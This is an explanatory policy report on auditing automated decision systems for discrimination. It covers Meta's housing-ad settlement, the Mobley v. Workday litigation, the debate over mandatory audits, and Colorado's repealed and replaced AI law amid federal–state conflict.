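The Justice Department had alleged that Meta's software showed housing adverts to audiences whose mix of sexes and races differed from that of the people advertisers had chosen to reach. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build a "variance reduction system" to narrow the difference. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Adverts compete in an auction for each place on a user's screen, and Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf. The system checks who has seen a housing advert so far, then adjusts the bids to reach more people from the group that has seen too little of it. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates their race with BISG.

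Let $e_g$ be group $g$'s share of all the adverts that Meta showed to the eligible audience over the past 30 days, and $d_g$ its share of the showings of this particular advert. The variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

If women received 55% of all adverts but 48% of the showings of a particular advert, their share of that advert was 7 percentage points lower and men's was 7 points higher. The variance is half the sum of these two differences, or 7%.

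The settlement set the share of adverts that had to stay within a limit, and raised that share in stages. The U.S. Department of Justice's letter to the court, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), gives the final targets. The last column of this table gives the results for May to August 2024 from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the outside reviewer, Guidehouse. All the figures are for adverts that Meta showed more than 1,000 times.

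| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| By sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| By estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| By estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for adverts with at least 300 showings.

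Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but this offers limited reassurance because Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data and checked that gaps in Meta's sampling were too small to change the outcome. But it could not inspect individual users' records, and it did not buy test adverts. Meta had proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent.

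#### What outside tests found

Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of otherwise identical test adverts and labelled one of each pair as a housing advert to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the eligible mix from the adverts that used the system, which makes a low variance more likely for those adverts. Even so, the system clearly changed who saw the adverts. The audience for one hair product advert was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% with it.

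The improvement meant that the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average. This loss was avoidable, because when the researchers split an advertiser's budget between groups instead, the adverts reached more people in every group than under Meta's system, and cost less.

The targets also had gaps. Meta had to balance the number of times it showed an advert, not the number of people who saw it. An advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. Meta could also choose which adverts missed the limit. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so a company could meet an 81% target without changing most of what users see. Imana and colleagues show that the settlement allowed this, but they do not show that Meta did it.

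Meta's baseline is also a weakness because it depends on earlier advert delivery. If a group already sees fewer adverts of all kinds, a perfectly compliant housing advert will repeat the difference. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide based on the same research, recommends goals that do not depend on earlier delivery.

Meta chose to extend the system to US job and credit adverts in October 2023, although the settlement set no targets for them, as Austin (2023) announced for the company in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result without the system. One advert shown to three sets of users is weak evidence, but it suggests that the legal target mattered more than the software.

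The agreement ended on 27 June 2026. Meta's page on the system has no update after December 2023, and neither the company nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether Meta still uses it. The department's page on the case lists five reviewer reports, the last from late 2024.

### When a test becomes evidence

Most companies have no agreed limit to meet, so a bad result matters mainly for how a court might treat it. California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules on employment discrimination, has rules on automated tools that took effect on 1 October 2025. These are separate from the privacy regulator's rules on risk assessments. They do not require employers to test the tools, but if an applicant sues, the court can consider any testing for bias, or the lack of it, including how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer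 responded. Employers must also keep the data from these systems for four years, so an applicant who sues late has a better chance of finding records.

The rules don't specify how much weight a court should give to any of this. An employer that found a ratio of 0.67 and did nothing could be worse off than one that never tested, because any company that tests creates evidence that others can use against it.

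Here is an invented case. A company thinks there is a 30% chance that its tool unlawfully disadvantages women. A test costs $20,000, correcting the tool costs $50,000, and losing a lawsuit would cost $4 million. If $p$ is the chance that the disparity exists, $q$ the chance of losing a lawsuit if it does, $T$ the cost of the test, $F$ the cost of the correction and $L$ the cost of losing, the expected cost of testing is

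$$C = T + p\,(F + qL)$$

A company that doesn't test pays only $p\,q\,L$. The chances of losing in this table are invented as well.

| What the company does | How the law treats it | Chance of losing if the disparity exists | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | No penalty for not testing | 5% | $60,000 |
| Tests and corrects | Applicants can obtain the result | 15% | $215,000 |
| Tests and corrects | The result stays secret | 3% | $71,000 |
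| Doesn't test | The court counts this against it | 10% | $120,000 |
| Tests and corrects | Applicants can obtain the result, but the court gives credit for the correction | 5% | $95,000 |

In the second row, the company has corrected the tool, but the women it rejected earlier now have proof of discrimination. Keeping the results secret removes most of the resulting cost, but not testing is still $11,000 cheaper. Testing is cheaper only when not testing also has a cost, as in the fourth row. California's approach could therefore work, but only if courts give employers enough credit for correcting the problems they find. Without that credit, an employer in this example would still save $95,000 by not testing.

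The New York employers that paid for audits and then withheld them may have reasoned in a similar way.

### Three ways to protect a company that tests

The first is **legal privilege**, which lets a company keep a test out of court. Any company can try to claim the ordinary privilege for communications with its lawyers. US lenders also have a special privilege under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which since 1996 has protected the results of a lender's "self-test" if the lender takes appropriate corrective action when it finds a likely violation. This privilege covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending pairs of testers to a branch, and not statistical analysis of the lender's existing loan files, so most of the disparity testing that lenders do on their models would fall outside it.

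The second is **a presumption of reasonable care**, under which a court assumes a company was careful if it followed certain steps, unless the other side proves otherwise. Colorado's AI law offered one before the state repealed it. The presumption helps a company most when the claim depends on carelessness. It would help less in a disparate-impact case, where the applicant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, unless the law also made it a defence to that claim.

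The third is **credit for testing**, which Massachusetts offers in its equal pay law. An employer has a defence to a pay discrimination claim if it has reviewed its pay in good faith within the past three years, the review was reasonable in detail and scope, and the employer can show reasonable progress in removing gaps between men and women.

Critics object that if any test earns protection, a company has an incentive to choose the one least likely to find a problem. The vendor of the résumé tool could run only a paired test on names, which would miss the penalty for employment gaps, or it could pool the results for all its clients' jobs. Either way, it would get the same protection as a vendor that had tested each job separately.

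The lending and Massachusetts rules partly answer this objection because they protect a company only if it acts to correct the problems it finds, and under the Massachusetts rule protection also depends on the quality of the review. But a company ordering a test can't be sure that a court will later find it thorough enough, so a cautious lawyer may advise against testing. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by specifying a minimum test, including separate results for each job with enough applicants. Companies would then probably do only the minimum, but that would still be better than letting them pick the easiest test.

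Secrecy, unlike credit, can also harm applicants the company has already rejected. If a privileged test finds a disparity and the company corrects it, future applicants benefit, but those already rejected may never learn that they had a claim.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California has tested several of these questions. Derek Mobley and three other job seekers are suing Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. They allege that its AI features are more likely to screen out applicants who are Black, disabled or over forty.

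#### Who can be liable

Workday did not choose whom to hire, so the court first had to decide whether anyone could sue a vendor. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The claim can go ahead, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that the software played that role.

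In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday won part of its motion because the plaintiffs had added material without the court's permission, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The judge called Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws don't apply to the dispute "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

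Employers would still be liable if vendors were too. Connecticut has gone further and, since October 2026, has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

#### What the plaintiffs have been able to see

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias tests and mostly failed to get them. They sought data on which groups people belonged to in the files Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this.

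On 29 May 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain the ruling in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice, not business use, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday had publicised its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but the court held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. The plaintiffs also argued, without success, that Workday had given some of its 2023 test data to an outside auditor.

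Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that defends employers, advise companies to put bias testing under the direction of their lawyers. This is sensible advice for a company, but under the ruling, a vendor that uses a test to decide which version of its tool to sell has a weaker claim to privilege because the test serves a business purpose. The tests that would most improve a tool may therefore be the hardest to protect, which gives vendors a reason to avoid them. A vendor can also tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people the tool rejected.

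The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. It found that Workday did not control the data, because Workday's contract gives each customer ownership of its own data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some of the employers the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday.

The plaintiffs did win access to reports that Workday files with the federal government as an employer, including its counts of staff by race and sex. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so the court considered these reports relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities. The reports are a poor substitute for an audit, because a count of employees doesn't show which applicants the software screened out.

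#### Where the case stands

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the much larger classes that the plaintiffs want, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

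Workday also compares 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features with nearly 500 that had not, and notes that applicants to both groups describe the same outcome, rejection or silence. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications fail at any employer. A useful test would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants, but the data don't include applicants' ages.

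Neither side appears to have used any vendor's audit as evidence on whether the software discriminates. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday breaks up the group suing over age discrimination, its members would have to sue individually, and each would have to show how software they have never seen treated their application.

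## The case for and against requiring audits by law

A company that tests for discrimination may create evidence against itself, so it can have good reasons not to look. Supporters of compulsory audits and assessments conclude that the law should make companies look. Their argument has six premises:

1. Automated systems discriminate often enough to matter.
2. The people they harm usually can't see it.
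3. Tests can find a useful share of the discrimination.
4. Organisations won't test adequately unless the law makes them.
5. Bad findings lead to corrections.
6. The gains exceed the costs.

The argument needs all six, and some have much better support than others.

### How common is the harm?

In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by automated systems. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI objects, among other things, that the legislature made no findings about the discrimination it wanted to prevent. The objection is fair, because a state that imposes costs on thousands of companies should be able to point to a problem. Even a measured disparity isn't enough to show discrimination, since an employer may be able to justify it.

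Supporters can answer with the pymetrics data, in which about a tenth of the positions tested showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received roughly 40,000 applications from Black people. Even if the employers could have justified half of the disparities, the rest would have affected many thousands of applications. The data are old and come from a single vendor, but better evidence is scarce partly because so few companies test their systems or open their records. Since a lack of evidence could be used to justify auditing almost anything, supporters still need some direct evidence for each kind of system they want to regulate.

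### Is existing discrimination law enough?

Opponents of a separate AI law argue that discrimination is already illegal, whether a person or a program makes the decision, so a new law would give nobody a new right to fair treatment and would make companies follow two sets of rules for the same conduct. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, took roughly this position in Colorado and urged legislators to strengthen existing civil rights law instead. Tomkowitz, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, made a related request that New York's City Council recognise existing requirements in industries with comprehensive oversight.

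US lending gives some support to the view that existing law is enough without mandatory audits, because regulators used ordinary civil rights statutes to get large lenders to test their models. But they did so by sending examiners, while employment law still relies mostly on rejected applicants, who can rarely see a disparity. The view has also become harder to defend since 2024, because it depends on someone enforcing the law and federal agencies have withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement.

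### Do audits find discrimination or excuse it?

Every test misses some kinds of discrimination, but a law can require several tests, which together would catch more. Nobody knows what share of discrimination they would catch, because the total amount is unknown.

A deeper worry for some critics is that an audit can make a bad system look respectable. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this risk "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict and turns it into a technical target. An auditor then checks the system against compliance measures, and the public sees the choice backed by the authority of an audit.

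Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag 10% of its 20,000 applicants for investigation, and the rate is the same for every ethnic group, so all the impact ratios are 1. If 5% of the flagged applicants have done anything wrong, the software delays payments to 1,900 honest people but still passes an audit based on those ratios. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to count such delays, and the work of appealing, as part of a system's performance. They also want auditors to ask who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation.

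Ragnedda and Ruiu nevertheless call audits necessary. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients opposed any use of an algorithm to flag applicants as suspicious. People who share that view can reasonably fear that debate about error rates will replace debate about whether to use the system.

The objection is a good reason not to treat an audit as permission, but a weaker reason not to require one. Without an audit, a harmful system would usually stay in use anyway. In Amsterdam, testing gave the city the evidence it needed to stop. A legislature can also ban some uses and require audits of others, as the EU has done by banning most software that infers employees' emotions at work. To limit false reassurance, it could forbid companies from advertising an audit as proof that a tool is fair.

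### Would companies test anyway?

Some companies check their systems for bias without being required to. Pymetrics was checking its models before New York City passed its law, and few employers want to buy a tool that could get them sued. Business groups therefore tend to prefer encouraging audits to requiring them. Tomkowitz told the council that the Chamber supports policies that promote responsible AI development, and proposed documented risk assessments for clearly defined high-risk uses instead of mandatory outside validation.

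A company that tests voluntarily also chooses the test, and pymetrics' pooled figures did not show the disparities at individual positions. Lenders test because examiners ask them to, while insurers, who mostly had no duty to test, did not do so regularly. This also supports requiring audits by law. However, New York employers have had such a duty since 2023, and few have published audits. The evidence favours enforced requirements, which is a narrower conclusion than supporters of mandates sometimes draw.

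### Corrections and quotas

A bad audit result leads to a correction only if someone with authority wants one. Lenders' executives can overrule their fairness teams, and a New York employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool. Supporters reply that the law can also require companies to correct unjustified disparities.

Some opponents object to requiring companies to monitor their systems' results and act on them before any court has found a violation. The federal government made this case when it joined xAI's lawsuit. In a complaint quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the government argued that results will inevitably include disparities, so a company will adjust its system until they disappear, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

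For example, the résumé tool shortlists 30 of 500 men and 20 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.67. A company that only wants to get above 0.8 could replace the three lowest-ranked men with the next three women. The shortlist would then have 27 men and 23 women, a ratio of 0.85. But three men would have lost their places because of their sex, which is disparate treatment. The company could instead remove the penalty for employment gaps, but this takes more work, and the ratio might still end up below 0.8.

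The objection is therefore strongest against numerical targets. It applies fairly well to Meta's housing settlement, although the Justice Department itself negotiated that agreement. It is weaker against a law that requires a company only to measure a disparity and explain it. Colorado's law had no target ratio, but the lack of one also creates a problem, because a nervous company can't tell how small a gap is safe and may try to eliminate it entirely. A good mandate would state that a justified disparity is lawful and that nobody may remove a disparity by adjusting scores according to race or sex.

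### What compliance costs

Opponents also argue that mandates hurt small firms most and delay useful systems. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami) reports that critics called the state's 2024 law unworkable and said it would stifle innovation and burden smaller companies disproportionately. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, warned that the law could "prevent the future of software from being in Colorado" (The Colorado Sun, 2026). If a tool is fairer than the recruiter it would replace, delaying it also hurts some of the applicants the law is supposed to protect.

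Mandatory audits burden small firms more partly because these firms spread the cost over fewer people. Suppose a test costs $20,000. An employer with 1,000 applicants pays $20 per applicant, while a vendor that screens 500,000 people pays four cents. This is a reason to have vendors do most of the testing, and they usually hold the records anyway. Colorado's 2024 law took a step in this direction by excusing deployers with fewer than 50 employees from doing their own assessments if they used the system as the vendor intended, did not train it on their own data and made the vendor's assessment available.

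There are few figures for what compliance costs. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its newest rules would cost businesses. Tomkowitz cited a Chamber report in which a majority of New York's small businesses were concerned about a patchwork of state AI and privacy laws, but that finding doesn't show how much compliance would cost them.

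When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. These figures are only a rough guide because the Commission was arguing for its own proposal, no vendor had yet complied, and the final text differs.

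The price of a test matters less than whether companies act on the result. Suppose a law makes companies test 1,000 positions at $2,000 each, for a total of $2 million, and 100 of the positions have a disparity that nobody could justify. The tests find 60 of these, and the companies correct 30, at a cost of about $67,000 per correction. In the pymetrics data, positions with adverse impact on Black applicants fell short by an average of about 140 recommendations. At that rate, the cost is a little under $500 for each additional person recommended. If the companies correct only five positions, it rises to nearly $2,900.

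The costs and detection rates in this example are invented, and it leaves out the time companies spend on false alarms. An applicant who is recommended also may not get the job. Still, an expensive audit that companies act on can be better value than a cheap one they ignore.

### Colorado's attempt

Colorado was the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but it repealed the law before it took effect. The repeal shows how hard it can be to keep a mandate in place, but Colorado's experience provides no evidence on whether a mandate reduces discrimination.

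Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, which it defined as those that were a substantial factor in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Vendors and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". Deployers also had to assess each system's impact every year. Some civil society groups wanted the law to require an outside auditor, but it did not.

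Polis signed reluctantly. In his signing letter, quoted by The Colorado Sun, he wrote that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent". That is a poor description of US employment law, which has covered unintentional disparate impact for more than fifty years. He also worried that different rules in every state would hamper innovation, a stronger objection.

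Within a month, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had promised to revise the law. Legislators failed to agree on changes in spring 2025. At a special session that August, consumer and labour groups backed a bill that would have made vendors and deployers jointly liable, but business groups opposed it. The legislature only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. According to xAI's complaint, Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, had called it "really problematic" earlier in August 2025.

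On 17 March 2026 a working group published a plan to drop the impact assessments, the yearly reviews and the duty to report discriminatory outcomes to the attorney general. xAI sued on 9 April. The lawsuit may have sped up the legislature, but the working group had already proposed the main concessions.

#### xAI's lawsuit

xAI makes Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that employers can use to screen résumés. Its complaint relies on four parts of the US Constitution:

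| Ground | xAI's argument | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Colorado would force xAI to make Grok promote the state's views, especially on racial justice | The law applied to decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters |
| Interstate commerce | The law reached work done entirely outside Colorado if a decision affected one resident | In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from farms in other states |
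| Vagueness | The law did not adequately define terms such as "historical discrimination" | The attorney general could clarify the terms in rules, though xAI objects to that power too |
| Equal protection | The law exempted differential treatment meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" | The exemption did not require anyone to treat people differently, and federal law still applied |

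Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, told The Colorado Sun that it was "about consequential decisions, not about freedom of speech". This seems right when an employer uses Grok to reject people, since a rejection is more than an opinion. But xAI may not be able to change how Grok ranks résumés without also changing what it writes elsewhere, so the free speech claim has some merit. The equal protection claim is probably stronger, because the law explicitly set different rules for two kinds of differential treatment.

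The US government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law. Three days later, at the parties' request, the court temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the law. The order also covered any replacement passed in the same legislative session.

#### The replacement

Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement. News From The States (2026) reported that a task force appointed by the governor had negotiated it in private, and that a Senate committee approved it unanimously four days after its introduction. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

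| | 2024 Act, never in force | 2026 Act, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Vendors and deployers had to use reasonable care | No specific duty |
| Analysing the system | Deployers had to assess its impact every year | No impact assessment |
| Discovering discrimination | The company had to tell the attorney general | No report |
| Informing people | Notice of the system's use, and reasons for an adverse decision | Notice of the system's use, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome |
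| Challenging a decision | Correction of data, and an appeal in some cases | Correction of data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, up to $20,000 per violation | The same, but until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation |

Colorado's new law requires less, but it does not always cover fewer organisations. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that it has no exemption for small organisations, whereas California's rules generally leave out businesses with less than about $28 million in yearly revenue unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data. Colorado's law covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. An employer that gave the résumé tool's score a weight of 30% would probably be covered, although it could avoid an audit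 in New York.

The sponsors argue that people who lose a job or a home because of a decision by software "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision" (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). Telling people more is a different way to address the problem that victims can't see discrimination.

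The new law would help a little if the résumé tool rejected a woman because of an employment gap. She would learn that the employer used the tool and what part it played. She could correct a wrong date but not the score, and her gap is real. She could also ask for a review by someone who has the power to overrule the tool and does not simply defer to it, which might get her an interview. But she would not learn that the tool selects women at two-thirds of the rate for men, because she would get an explanation of only her own case, and the disparity is visible only across many decisions.

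The law also requires vendors to give deployers documents on a tool's known risks and limitations, and requires both to keep records for three years. Those records could help in a later discrimination case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* also reports that courts will divide liability under the state's discrimination laws between vendor and deployer according to fault, and that neither can use a contract to pass its own liability to the other. This gives both a reason to test the tool, though a weaker one than a direct duty to test.

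#### How each side sees the result

Industry complained mainly about the burden, and although the new law removed most of the duties it disliked, business groups have kept pressing for changes. In October 2026 Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations, or else a grace period or staged start dates. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw argued that this statement doesn't bind the office. Technology and banking groups also objected to the timetable and to possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

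Groups on the other side were divided. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, a privacy and civil rights organisation, regrets the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements". It also objects that the law exempts many industries and doesn't let individuals sue under it. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of progressive and labour groups, was "cautiously optimistic" about the compromise, according to News From The States' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*. In October, EPIC and two consumer groups asked the attorney general for stronger rules.

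The new law may take effect on 1 January before the attorney general can enforce it. Under the court's order, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterward. If the state adopted the rules on 31 December, xAI could file as late as 28 January, and the judge would then need time to decide. As worded, the restriction covers violations by any company, not just xAI. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of xAI's claims moot, but the case was still open in mid-November.

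### The federal position and the states' reply

The federal campaign against Colorado's law followed a broader change in policy. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the order, such liability all but presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, and so pushes employers towards racial balancing. The order directed agencies to give these cases low priority and the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose the same liability. The EEOC carried out this policy by closing investigations, and the CFPB did so by rewriting its lending rule.

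The order exaggerates how much a disparity proves, because an employer can still justify the practice that caused it. But the concern it raises about incentives has some basis, since a similar concern leads lenders to keep demographic data from their developers.

A second order, in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and sought to restrict federal broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order said that Colorado's law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid disparities. Accuracy and equal selection rates can conflict, but when a model is built to predict a poor target, as the health-care algorithm was, correcting the target can reduce a disparity and make the model more accurate about what matters.

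An executive order can't override a state law by itself. Pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, normally requires a statute or a regulation that a statute authorises. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the administration published a framework calling for a prohibition on state laws that make AI models change content for "partisan or ideological agendas". Congress does not appear to have passed such a prohibition by early December 2026.

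Federal pressure continued after the repeal. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a new federal proposal against state AI laws in July named Colorado's law, even though the state had already replaced it. In August, Brown (2026), in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, reported that civil rights advocates feared new federal policies would make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory systems.

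Fourteen state attorneys general replied on 17 September 2026 with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which states that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes through orders, rules or memoranda. The signatories include California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, but not Colorado. They argue that looking at a policy's effects can also expose well-disguised intentional discrimination.

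The attorneys general are right about executive orders, but their guidance creates no new duties. It does not require companies to test their systems, and it can't make federal agencies enforce the federal statutes. The attorneys general are mainly warning companies in their states that they still face legal risk if they stop testing.

The larger dispute is about the Constitution. In the Colorado case, the Justice Department (2026) argued that a state violates equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. The attorneys general call disparate-impact liability constitutional. If the courts accepted the department's argument, the damage would go well beyond audit laws, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds every state and much of state discrimination law also relies on disparate-impact liability. The Colorado court has not yet ruled on the argument, and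 may never do so if the repeal ends the case.
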